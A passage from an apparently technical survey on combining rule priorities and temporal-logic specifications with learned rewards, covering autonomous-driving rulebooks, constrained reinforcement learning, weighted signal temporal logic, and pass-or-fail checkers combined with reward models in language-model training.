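A priority ranking can also produce a pass-or-fail verdict that depends on the circumstances. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) reject a trajectory if they can find a controller that violates the ranked rules less. By this test, run C passes when a bed blocks the corridor and there is no better option, but fails in an empty corridor. Joining the requirements with "or" could not express this fallback. However, a bad trajectory passes if the search misses a better one.

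### Outcomes that the priorities leave unranked

Some rules have no agreed order of priority. Censi and colleagues describe a car that meets an obstacle and has four possible trajectories. Trajectory *a* stays behind the obstacle, *b* passes it within the lane but too closely, and *c* and *d* keep their distance but cross the lane boundary, with *d* taking the longer path. Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority, and keeping the path short has the lowest. Clearance and lane keeping rank between them, but neither ranks above the other.

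Under these priorities, *a* is the worst trajectory and *c* is better than *d*, but *b* is incomparable with both *c* and *d*. Incomparability differs from a tie, because if *b* tied with *c*, it would also have to be better than *d*. Censi and colleagues consider this useful because it lets implementers choose an order where the specification doesn't set one. Ranking clearance above lane keeping gives the order *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the opposite priority gives *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*.

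Giving two rules equal rank doesn't settle a conflict between them. If one trace breaks the first rule less but the second rule more than another trace does, the two traces can't be ranked until the designer merges the rules, for example with a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues estimate that fully covering the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. That averages about 17 rules per group, so a planner that needs a complete ranking would still depend on many trade-off rates between rules in the same group.

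*Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2023) extends incomplete rankings to uncertain environments. It describes the preferences with a preference automaton, which reads the trace step by step, like the automata for Boolean tasks. Its final state assigns the trace to one of several classes of outcome instead of accepting or rejecting it. A graph shows which classes rank above which others.

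A stochastic ordering compares policies by their probabilities of ending in each class or a better one. A policy dominates another if none of these probabilities is lower and at least one is higher. A policy is most preferred if no other policy dominates it.

The most-preferred policies have been proved to be exactly the Pareto-optimal ones in a decision process with several objectives. Each state of this process pairs a state of the environment with a state of the automaton. Each class has its own objective, which equals 1 if the run ends in that class or a better one and 0 otherwise. The expected value of each objective is then one of the probabilities in the stochastic ordering, so dominance in that ordering is the same as Pareto dominance.

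For example, the hospital's policy P is sometimes late, and its policy Q sometimes comes too close to someone. If lateness and closeness are incomparable, the comparison uses each policy's probabilities of meeting both requirements, of keeping clear of people, and of being on time. In that case neither policy dominates the other, as before.

Ranking a late run above a close one isn't enough to decide between P and Q. Q has the higher probability of the best outcome (0.92 against 0.90), while P has the higher probability of an outcome at least as good as a late run (1.00 against 0.92). An order over outcomes does not determine whether two extra perfect runs in a hundred are worth eight near collisions. To select P, the hospital must apply the priority to the probabilities, by maximising the probability of clearance first.

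### The smallest breach of a higher rule

A serious drawback of strict priority is that the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs any improvement on a lower one. A robot that keeps 1.00 m away and arrives an hour late ranks above one that keeps 0.99 m away and arrives on time. No hospital would want this ranking unless the exact one-metre threshold mattered.

In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, a planner receives false information that two vehicles have appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, while the car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and can't stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, where the car has more distance to slow down before the impact. If collisions that are the car's fault rank above collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane and accepts the faster impact, because under this ranking even the smallest reduction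 in fault outweighs any increase in impact speed.

An obvious fix is to ignore small differences on the higher rule. Suppose the hospital treats two shortfalls in clearance as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1 m, and then compares lateness. Three further runs show the problem:

| Run | Clearance shortfall | Lateness |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0 m | 20 s |
| F | 0.08 m | 10 s |
| G | 0.16 m | 0 s |

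F beats E because their shortfalls count as equal and F is less late. G beats F for the same reason. But the shortfalls of E and G differ by 0.16 m, so E beats G on clearance. A planner that compares these runs in pairs could keep replacing E with F, F with G, and G with E indefinitely.

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied such cycles in human choices in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Some participants chose the gamble with the larger prize when the chances of winning were close, but the gamble with the better chance when the chances were far apart, so their choices formed the same kind of cycle.

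There are several ways to avoid the cycle:

- The hospital can allow every run the same fixed shortfall. If the first 0.1 m counts as zero, the excess is 0 for E and F and 0.06 m for G, which gives the order F, E, G. This is equivalent to lowering the required distance to 0.9 m, so the smallest breach problem returns at 0.9 m.
- It can round shortfalls down to fixed steps, much as a planner does when it packs violations into one number. With steps of 0.1 m, the order is again F, E, G. Shortfalls of 0.01 m and 0.09 m then count as equal, but 0.09 m and 0.11 m do not.
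- It can find the smallest shortfall among the available runs, discard every run more than 0.1 m worse, and choose the least late of the rest. This selects F from the three. If E were unavailable, it would select G, so the choice between F and G depends on a run that the robot doesn't take.
- It can set an exchange rate. If one centimetre counts as much as one second, the totals are 20 for E, 18 for F and 16 for G. This gives a consistent order with no sudden edge, but it requires the number that the priority order was meant to avoid.

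The first two remedies seem best when there is a separate reason for the threshold, such as the accuracy of the distance sensor. Otherwise, it is hard to see why a difference of one centimetre should matter greatly at one distance and not at all at another.

### Human comparisons of driving

Whether strict priority matches human judgement is partly an empirical question. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, made 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenarios. They showed people pairs of videos in which a car handled the same scenario in two ways, and asked which driving was more reasonable. Sixty-five annotators with driving experience in North America made 40,560 comparisons of 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

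Experts who had not seen the data wrote a rulebook of 14 rules. It gives top priority to avoiding collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles. Rules about clearance, lanes and speed come lower down. The rulebook left 118 pairs unranked, mostly because it sets no priority between clearance on the left and on the right. On the other pairs, its ranking matched the crowd's overall ranking 78.9% of the time. The median annotator agreed with the crowd's ranking 84.1% of the time.

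Helou and colleagues also trained several models on the comparisons, using the same 14 violation scores, and tested them on scenarios left out of the training. For the pairs that the rulebook left unranked, they used a small decision tree. These were some of the results:

| Model | All pairs | Pairs on which more than 90% of annotators agreed | Pairs on which at most 60% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
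| Random forest | 82.3% | 93.3% | 60.9% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 90.4% | 54.3% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 86.8% | 57.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 86.4% | 56.5% |

Logistic regression gives each rule a fixed weight, so it is the closest of these models to a weighted reward. Its overall advantage over the rulebook is well within the variation between test sets. This is a good result for the rulebook, since nobody fitted it to the data.

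On the 763 pairs with near-unanimous answers, the priority order had an error rate of 13.2%, or about 100 mistakes that disagreement between annotators can't explain. The random forest made about half as many mistakes from the same violation scores, which suggests that the rules held useful information that the priority order did not use.

Strict priority failed on one pair of videos. In the first, the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. In the second, it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, which breaks a higher-priority rule. The rulebook therefore ranked the first video higher, but all 14 annotators chose the second. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of a higher-priority rule when it falls below a threshold learned from data.

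Other mistakes had different causes. In one pair, the rulebook penalised a car for passing too near a pedestrian on the pavement, but none of the 14 annotators preferred the car that changed lanes to stay farther away. The required distance was probably too large. The rulebook also had no rule about giving way at pedestrian crossings. Correcting or adding rules would fix such mistakes without changing how the rulebook combines its rules.

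In another pair, the car hit a vehicle in one case and a vulnerable road user in the other. The rulebook and 29 of 34 annotators ranked the collision with the vehicle as better, but the random forest and logistic regression ranked it as worse. About 14% of the pairs contained collisions, so the models had examples to learn from. For a rule this important, a guarantee seems worth some loss of accuracy elsewhere. Censi and colleagues take a similar view of the whole hierarchy, placing human safety at the top and leaving the other priorities open to discussion.

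The study covers sunny weather on two simple maps, without traffic lights or cyclists. Its videos did not always show clearly whether there was a collision. Writing larger rulebooks by hand would also be laborious, because the number of rule pairs that may need a priority rises from 91 with 14 rules to 19,900 with 200.

### Planning with strict priorities

Finding the best trajectory under a priority order is a separate problem from defining the order. The usual method, preemptive optimisation, minimises the most important violation first, then minimises the next one without making the first worse, and so on. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, point out that the early stages ignore the lower-priority rules. If the optimiser settles on a poor solution at one stage, the later stages may be unable to leave it.

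A weighted sum combines all the rules, but with fixed weights a large enough gain on a lower-priority rule can outweigh a breach of a higher-priority one. If the hospital robot's score is the shortfall in metres plus *w* times the lateness in seconds, treating a 1 cm shortfall as worse than an hour's delay requires *w* to be less than 0.01/3,600, or about 0.0000028. A smaller shortfall requires a smaller *w*, so no positive value works for every pair of runs.

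Penlington and colleagues therefore let the weights change while the optimiser runs. Their method, Lexicographic Descent, minimises

*r*₀(*x*) + *w*₁(*k*)*r*₁(*x*) + *w*₂(*k*)*r*₂(*x*) + …

where *r*₀ is the most important rule and *k* counts the rounds of optimisation. As *k* grows, each weight becomes negligible compared with the one before it. The lower rules can thus guide the search early on, and the strict order emerges in the limit. Under certain conditions, the method converges to points where no small change improves the top rule. Such points need not be the best ones overall.

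If the weight on the lower-priority rule shrinks too fast, the rule loses its influence before it has moved the solution far enough. In a two-dimensional test problem with 10,000 random starting points, the optimiser found the best solution from 2.5% of them when the weight fell exponentially, from 73.5% when it fell in proportion to about 1/*k*, and from all of them when it fell more slowly than that.

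Penlington and colleagues then compared the method with preemptive optimisation on simulated driving scenarios built from recorded traffic. The rules covered, in order of priority, collision avoidance, the correct carriageway, the speed limit, arrival and lane keeping. The two methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios, and the new method had lower average violations of all five rules. In two scenarios, the preemptive method left the road and stopped.

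In a harder scenario with 15 variants, a vehicle cut in front of the car and braked to join a traffic jam. Since arrival ranked above lane keeping, the best response was to move into the free lane. The car did so in 14 variants with Lexicographic Descent, but stayed behind the traffic in all 15 with the preemptive method. Lexicographic Descent produced the better-ranked trajectory in 13 variants.

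Lexicographic Descent won more of these variants, but applying the same priorities to the average violations ranks the preemptive method first. The mean violation of the collision-avoidance rule was 0.0038 for Lexicographic Descent and 0.000056 for the preemptive method. Lexicographic Descent also had a higher mean violation of the carriageway rule, 0.051 against 0, because in one variant the other vehicle pushed the car onto the shoulder. It could win a variant only if its collision-avoidance violation was at most 0.001 higher than the preemptive method's, so most of the excess on that rule must come from the two variants it lost.

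### Priorities under uncertainty

Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks make this choice explicit. A planner can't know how other people will react, so each trajectory has a range of possible violation scores for each rule. For every rule *r*, the designer chooses a risk measure ρ, which turns this range into one number, and a threshold γ. The trajectory's score is then

max(ρ − γ, 0).

The risk measure could be the average violation, the worst case, or the level that the violation stays within with a chosen probability. The resulting scores form an ordinary rulebook, so the comparison can't be cyclic. Like the hospital robot's fixed allowance, the threshold avoids cycles because it applies to each trajectory separately rather than to the difference between two.

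Wongpiromsarn's example is a car travelling at 15 m/s with pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. Slowing down can make them think that the car is giving way, which makes them more likely to step out. The collision score is the square of the speed at impact:

| Trajectory | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Collision score if one does | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep the same speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
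| slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| brake hard and stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| keep the same speed and move 1 m aside | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gently reduces the worst case but increases the average. The rulebook ranks lane keeping below collisions, and traffic flow and passenger comfort below lane keeping, with no order between those two. If the average is the risk measure and all thresholds are zero, the best trajectory is to brake hard, because moving aside breaks the lane rule. Strict priority would thus stop the car for pedestrians who will almost certainly stay on the pavement.

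Other settings make each of the remaining trajectories best. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps its speed. If the collision threshold is strict but the lane rule allows a deviation of 1 m, the car moves aside. If the limit on the worst-case collision score is at least 175 but less than 225, the car slows down gently. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every attitude to risk, and argues that the formalism at least makes the reasons for a choice easy to explain to a regulator.

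Wongpiromsarn proves that any trajectory within every rule's threshold is optimal. Generous thresholds therefore bring back the limits of a Boolean specification, because all the trajectories within them tie. To rank these trajectories, a designer needs at least one rule with a threshold low enough to distinguish them. Existing planning algorithms for rulebooks apply only when the risk measure is an average and violations add up over time.

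The hospital's policy P has an average clearance shortfall of 0, while policy Q averages 0.064 m because it falls short by 0.8 m in 8% of runs. P ranks higher if the clearance threshold is zero, but with a threshold of 0.1 m, both policies score 0 on clearance and Q ranks higher because it is never late.

Averaging also makes the scale of a violation score matter again. A 1% chance of a 0.8 m shortfall averages 0.008 m, which is better than the 0.01 m average from a 10% chance of a 0.1 m shortfall. If the designer squares the shortfalls first, the averages are 0.0064 and 0.001, and the order reverses. A designer who ranks policies by average violation therefore has to decide how much worse a large breach is than a small one, even if the rules are in strict order of priority.

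## Logical requirements combined with a learned preference in planning and robotics

Grades, scales and priorities require the designer to state how outcomes compare. Many people can't do this, but they can tell which of two runs they prefer. With a hybrid objective, they write the requirements in logic, and a reward learned from their choices or demonstrations ranks the behaviours that meet those requirements. For the hospital robot, the formula would reject runs C and D, and a reward fitted to patients' choices would rank A and B.

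Learning everything from people would be riskier, because people don't always prefer acceptable behaviour. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of drivers who sometimes prefer to roll illegally past a stop sign instead of stopping completely.

### Constraints and penalties

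The constrained form of a hybrid objective is

maximise E[*R*] subject to P(φ) ≥ *p*,

where E[*R*] is a policy's expected reward, P(φ) is its satisfaction probability, and *p* is a floor that the designer chooses. The penalised form drops the floor and subtracts an amount λ for every run that violates the formula:

maximise E[*R*] − λ(1 − P(φ)).

Under a penalty, enough reward can make up for any number of violations. Suppose the hospital has three policies to choose from and sets the penalty at 60:

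| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Expected reward | Penalised score | Penalised score if all rewards double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | 0.99 | 10 | 9.4 | 19.4 |
| brisk | 0.95 | 14 | 11.0 | 25.0 |
| reckless | 0.60 | 30 | 6.0 | 36.0 |

The brisk policy ranks first initially, but doubling the rewards puts the reckless one first, even though it doesn't change the order of the policies by reward alone. This is a particular problem for learned rewards, because people's choices often show the order of the options but not the scale. A floor of 0.95 selects the brisk policy on either scale.

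A floor on the satisfaction probability also permits violations that increase reward, but only up to a limit. With a floor of 0.90, for example, the best solution mixes the brisk and reckless policies so that violations are as frequent as the floor allows. A stricter version maximises the satisfaction probability first and uses reward only to break ties. It selects the careful policy.

A large enough penalty has the same effect as this strict version under certain conditions. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, replace the satisfaction probability with a score that is easier to learn from, and multiply it by λ. They prove that the best policy must have the highest possible score if

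λ > (*R*max − *R*min) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where *R*max and *R*min are the largest and smallest rewards for one step, γ is the discount factor, and ε is a gap between the highest score and the scores of all policies that fall short of it. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, λ must exceed 10,000. Designers often don't know whether such a gap exists, so Shah and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune.

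### Policy optimisation under temporal-logic constraints

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* that real tasks combine required objectives with merely desirable ones, and that a single cost function does not distinguish between them. In one of their examples, a computer must send a packet safely to another. On one of two possible routes, a hacker always reads the packet but passes it on. On the other, a hacker steals it with probability *p*, and otherwise it arrives safely.

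The second route is better because it is at least sometimes safe. Suppose, though, that costs apply only to the final states, *R* for "received" and *S* for "stolen", and the agent minimises its long-run average cost. The first route then costs *R* and the second costs *pS* + (1 − *p*)*R*, so the second has the lower cost only if the designer assigns a higher cost to receiving the packet than to having it stolen. The formula "always be safe" avoids this problem because the first route satisfies it with probability 0 and the second with probability 1 − *p*. The designer could also fix the problem by recording in the state whether anyone has read the packet, so the example is partly another argument for memory.

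Voloshin and colleagues use the strict version of the constraint. They look for the policy with the lowest average cost over successful runs, considering only policies with the highest probability of satisfying the specification. They prefer this to requiring a minimum probability because such thresholds are hard to set and interpret.

Their algorithm needs a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state, and a known lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities. It first finds groups of states in which the agent can stay forever while satisfying the formula, then computes the lowest-cost behaviour within each group. Finally, it finds a route that gives the agent the best chance of reaching one of the groups, at the lowest cost. With high probability, the resulting policy's satisfaction probability and cost are within chosen error margins of the best values.

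In a simulated Pacman game, the agent had to collect food and always avoid a ghost. The new method's probability of satisfying the task approached 1 much faster than an earlier learning method's, whether or not the earlier method was given hand-made hints. The theory required about 350 samples of each state-action pair for the first stage alone, but the algorithm found a good policy after 11. In a second test, where a car had to reach a flag, the earlier method did relatively well with hints and failed without them.

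When a formula has no deadline, minimising cost can make required visits rarer than most designers would want. In another of the paper's examples, a loop costs 4 per step but never passes through the state that the agent must keep visiting. The agent can stay in the loop and leave it at random with a tiny probability. It then satisfies the formula with probability 1 at an average cost close to 4, and leaving even less often lowers the cost further. Voloshin and colleagues suggest adding a time limit to the formula or using a cost that favours quick, repeated visits. Such a cost can't reduce the probability of satisfying the formula, because it only ranks policies for which that probability is already the highest possible.

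This method works with a finite list of states. Shah and colleagues extend it to continuous environments and neural networks, using the penalised form. They report that the learned policies often ignore the formula entirely, because the agent gets no reward for satisfying it until it has completed the whole task. In one simulated world, the agent must keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region and never enter a blue one, while small purple regions give ordinary reward. An agent trained on the plain sum of the two objectives pursued the purple regions and neglected the task.

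Their remedy gives partial credit for progress through the formula's automaton, measured along whichever accepting path the agent has followed furthest. In three continuous control domains, it outperformed existing reward-shaping methods at finding policies that satisfy the formula and earn a high reward.

Some research on logical specifications has no second objective. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained to follow such specifications, ranks policies only by their probability of satisfying them.

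### Learning a reward when the formula is known

In these papers, the designer supplies the rewards. Wen, Papusha and Topcu (2017), in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, instead learn a reward from an expert's demonstrations and supply a co-safe formula as extra information. The formula, the model of the environment and a list of features stay fixed. The algorithm learns a weight for each feature, and the weighted sum of the features is the reward. The policy chooses actions with a higher long-run reward more often, but gives every action some chance of being chosen.

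The algorithm looks for weights θ that maximise

log *L*(θ) + μ Σ P*ₛ*(φ),

where *L*(θ) is the likelihood of the demonstrations, P*ₛ*(φ) is the probability of satisfying the formula from starting state *s*, and μ sets the importance of the formula. This is a penalised form, so the formula influences the reward but does not filter the policies.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The agent had to visit two green cells in any order, finish at a yellow cell and avoid red cells. All the demonstrations started from the same cell, and none entered the upper right corner. The experiment compared three amounts of information:

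- Without the formula, the algorithm learned to copy the demonstrated moves and head for the yellow cell. It gave negative weights to the features for reaching green cells and avoiding red ones, so it had not understood the task.
- With the formula's automaton as memory, the probability of success rose greatly. The weight on avoiding red cells stayed small, however, and the agent did worst in the corner without demonstrations.
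- With the full objective and μ = 0.01, the weight on avoiding red cells became almost as large as the weight on copying the expert. The probability of success averaged 0.999 over all starting cells and was never below 0.962.

Changing μ strongly affected the average probability of success but barely changed the likelihood of the demonstrations. Many rewards therefore explained the expert's behaviour about equally well, and the formula helped select one that also worked elsewhere. This is encouraging, but the test used one small grid, and the designers had already supplied a feature for avoiding red cells.

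### Weights that change the robustness value but not the verdict

A different approach builds the preference into the formula. Weighted signal temporal logic, which Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta introduced in 2021, attaches positive weights to the parts of an STL formula and to moments in time. In the version that Karagulle and colleagues use, the standard rules then apply to the weighted values, so "and" returns

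min(*w*₁*r*₁, *w*₂*r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the values of the two conditions. Positive weights don't change any signs, so they can affect how well a trace scores, but not whether it passes.

For the hospital robot, the weights set how many metres of clearance one second is worth, so the hospital can learn this rate from patients' choices instead of picking it. For example, a preference for run B over run A implies that one second is worth more than 2 cm of clearance. Among passing runs, a lower weight on clearance makes clearance matter more, because the clearance margin is then more likely to be the smallest value.

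To learn the weights, Karagulle and colleagues show people pairs of behaviours and look for weights that give the preferred behaviour the higher value in each pair. If no weights fit every choice, they maximise the number of pairs ordered correctly. They prove that weights between 0 and 1 are sufficient, so they can search simply by drawing many sets of weights at random and keeping the best set. They also tried a gradient-based search.

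Some requirements cannot be met with a margin. A complete stop, for example, means a speed of exactly zero, so the ordinary robustness value of the stop-sign rule can never be positive. Karagulle and colleagues replace the zero-speed condition with a signal that is +∞ when the car is stationary and −∞ otherwise. The other parts of the formula then determine the ranking of runs that satisfy the rule.

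### A study of driving preferences

They tested the method in two simulated scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, with eight participants in each. For each scenario, they generated 100 trajectories that obeyed the traffic rule and arranged them in 50 pairs. Participants chose the behaviour they preferred in each pair. The algorithms learned from 35 of a participant's choices and predicted the other 15, and the researchers repeated this with ten random splits. For comparison, they used two standard methods, a Bradley–Terry model (which treats choices as random but more likely to favour the higher-scoring option) and a support vector machine (a type of classifier). These were the average accuracies on the choices left out of training:

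| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weighted STL, gradient-based search | 72.4% | too slow to run |
| Bradley–Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

With so few participants, the differences at the stop sign are too small to matter. Some of the errors probably come from the participants, who did not always give the same answers when asked the stop-sign questions twice. All the methods did worse on the less consistent participants.

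The methods differed much more when a pair included a violation. The researchers trained them on one participant's choices at the stop sign, using only rule-following behaviour, and then tested them on 100 pairs in which one car broke the rule. The Bradley–Terry model preferred the rule-following car in 40% of the pairs and the support vector machine in 31%. Weighted STL did so in every pair, as its semantics guarantee.

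After training on 50 additional pairs with a violation, the two standard methods reached 87% and 100% on the remaining 50. Examples of violations can therefore teach much of the rule, but 50 correct answers out of 50 are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%.

Random search does not guarantee the best weights. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, take logarithms, which turn products of weights and margins into sums, and remove the parts of the formula that can't affect a trace's value. Standard optimisation software can then find the best weights, given enough time. They learned weights from the finishing orders of three Formula 1 races at Monza and used them to predict the order of a fourth. Excluding cars that did not start or finish, accuracy on the training races rose from an average of 86.7% with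 random search to 92.9%, but accuracy on the fourth race was 81.7%, slightly below random search's average of 82.5%.

### How much users value the rules they wrote

People may also write preferences as requirements. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, asked users to draw traffic rules for a transport robot on a map of an industrial facility, where they could mark roads, areas to avoid and zones with a speed limit. The robot began by obeying all the rules. The system then showed the user two routes for the same task, with the duration of each and the rules it would break, and the user chose the better one.

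The system assumes that each rule has a hidden weight, measured in time. A route's score, where lower is better, is its duration plus the weights of the rules it breaks, minus a bonus for using marked roads. Suppose a shortcut breaks a rule to avoid an area, saves 25 seconds and makes no other difference. If the user rejects the shortcut, the rule's weight must be at least 25 seconds, and if they accept it, at most 25 seconds. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the system stops asking questions early if all the remaining combinations lead to the same routes.

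Thirty-one people took part, most of them from a university engineering faculty. They wrote between 10 and 38 rules each and answered up to 20 questions. Thirty of them accepted at least one route that departed from their original specification, and on average they accepted the alternative in 44% of the questions. Before the questions, the rules made the robot's tasks take 1.81 times as long as they would without rules. Afterwards, the tasks took 1.55 times as long, a reduction of about 14%.

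Some time saving was to be expected, since the robot started with the strictest reading of every rule and the system chose questions with large potential time savings. The study also didn't measure how well the learned weights predict new choices, so it has no accuracy figure to compare with that of Karagulle and colleagues. Four participants gave answers that no set of weights could explain. Others complained that both routes were undesirable, or would have given up a minor rule but rejected the route because it also broke a major one. Almost half of the participants wanted to change their rules during the questions, which suggests that they had not foreseen the rules' effects.

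### Objections and replies

A hybrid objective may give no guidance when the agent can't meet the requirement. If no policy reaches the floor, the constrained problem has no solution. Voloshin and colleagues' strict version still picks the policy with the best chance of success, but if that chance is zero, all policies tie, and the cost can't break the tie because it counts only successful runs.

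Penalties and weighted STL do rank failures, but the ranking may not be one that anybody chose. The participants in the driving study compared only behaviours that passed, so their choices are not direct evidence of which violation is worse. In the hospital example, every rate above 2 cm per second fits a patient who prefers B to A, but rates above 40 cm per second also rank the near collision D above the late run C. The hospital would have to ask about failures too, or set priorities among them. The weights of Wilde and colleagues are more useful here because they come from choices about which rules to break.

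A mistaken requirement can also override a correct preference. Suppose the hospital requires the robot to stay 2 m from people in a corridor too narrow for it to pass anyone at that distance. Patients might consistently prefer a robot that passes slowly at 1 m, but no weights in weighted STL can rank that behaviour above one that satisfies the formula. Karagulle and colleagues intend this, so that a preference for rolling stops cannot override the law. But their study could not have exposed a bad rule, because every trajectory they showed obeyed the rules.

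Wen and colleagues partly address the problem of incomplete formulas. When they removed the requirement to avoid red cells, the agent still learned from the demonstrations to avoid them from most starting cells. Its overall performance was only slightly worse, though it did much worse from some cells next to obstacles. This test covers only a missing rule. For a rule that wrongly forbids something, the system of Wilde and colleagues seems better, because users can see what they give up by keeping the rule and can relax it. Legal and safety rules can stay outside the learning process, but someone has to decide which rules those are.

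The learned preference is not guaranteed to hold outside its training data. In the Formula 1 study, the researchers also tried a formula without lap times. When they included cars that did not start or finish, its accuracy was 90.2% on the training races but 64.7% on the fourth race. The formula with lap times scored 85.3% on both. The choice of formula therefore affects how well the preference generalises, as well as which behaviours pass.

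Defenders can reply that if the reward only ranks acceptable behaviours, a bad reward leads at worst to the least desirable of them. This holds for weighted STL whenever a passing behaviour is available, and for the strict version of the constraint up to its margin of error. It does not hold for a penalty, since a learned reward that is far too high in an unfamiliar situation can outweigh any fixed λ. With a floor of 0.95, a bad reward can still affect which violations occur in the other 5% of runs and how serious they are. All these limits depend on the model of the environment. If the simulator underestimates how often people step out of side rooms, the hospital's robot will break its distance rule more often than the calculation allows, however good the learned reward is.

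## Pass-or-fail checkers combined with learned scores in language-model training

Developers of language models also combine Boolean specifications with learned rewards. Here the policy is the model, a trace is its answer to a prompt, and the specification is a checker, a program that accepts or rejects the answer. A checker for code runs unit tests, and a checker for mathematics extracts the final result, simplifies it and compares it with a reference. Language-model training usually merges the checker's verdict and the learned score into a single reward, whereas robot planners can use a specification to restrict the choice of policy.

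### Learning from groups of answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an answer earns 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. Developers have trained reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 in this way. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. In the form that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use, answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ has the advantage

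*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers pass, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58.

If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a central weakness of pass-or-fail rewards. If each answer passes independently with probability *p*, the chance that all eight get the same verdict is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. This is less than 1% when *p* is 0.5, but 43% when *p* is 0.1 and 92% when *p* is 0.01. A checker therefore does little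 to help a model with problems it almost never solves.

### Coarse verdicts and mistaken ones

A checker may fail every answer in a group for two reasons. All the answers may be wrong, in which case the verdicts are correct but don't distinguish a slip in the last line from nonsense. A graded score can make that distinction. Alternatively, the checker may have rejected some right answers by mistake, for example because of punctuation or because a set lists its elements in a different order. Fixing this requires a better checker.

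To measure how often checkers make mistakes, Tao and colleagues had three language models each answer the same 250 mathematics problems, chosen because their answers are hard to check, and compared several checkers on the resulting 750 answers. They also tested a reward model, a network that scores mathematical solutions on a continuous scale, by accepting every answer above a chosen score. Recall is the share of correct answers that a method accepts, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

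| Method | Recall | Precision | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, strictest | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Rule-based checker, medium | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based checker, best | 68.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained as a checker | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, loosest threshold | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, strictest threshold | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

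Judging from these figures, slightly more than half of the 750 answers were correct, so the strictest checker rejected roughly 350 correct answers. Recall would be higher on ordinary problems, because the problems in this test set were chosen to be difficult for checkers. Nearly all the rule-based checkers' mistakes are rejections of correct answers, so an answer they accept is almost certainly right. The reward model accepts most of the correct answers, but at its loosest threshold it also accepts nearly half of the wrong ones. Its highest overall accuracy at any threshold was 75.6%, compared with 83.7% for the best rule-based checker.

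### Rescaling learned scores within each verdict

Adding the reward model's score to the checker's result, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, can rank a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose two passing answers have learned scores of 5 and 2, and two failing answers have 4 and 1. The sums are then 6 and 3 for the passing answers and 4 and 1 for the failing ones. GRPO compares each sum with the group average, here 3.5, so it would make the failing answer with a sum of 4 more likely and the passing answer with a sum of 3 less likely.

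HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues developed at Meta, prevents this by rescaling the learned scores separately among the passing and the failing answers. If *s* is an answer's learned score, and *s*min and *s*max are the lowest and highest scores among answers with the same verdict, the reward is

−α + 2α(*s* − *s*min)/(*s*max − *s*min) for a failing answer, and

(1 − β) + 2β(*s* − *s*min)/(*s*max − *s*min) for a passing answer.

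A tiny constant in the denominator avoids division by zero. The designer chooses α and β, which set the range of rewards on each side. With both at 0.1, the example becomes:

| Checker's verdict | Learned score | Plain sum | Advantage from plain sum | HERO reward | Advantage from HERO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | 5 | 6 | +1.39 | 1.1 | +1.18 |
| pass | 2 | 3 | −0.28 | 0.9 | +0.78 |
| fail | 4 | 4 | +0.28 | 0.1 | −0.78 |
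| fail | 1 | 1 | −1.39 | −0.1 | −1.18 |

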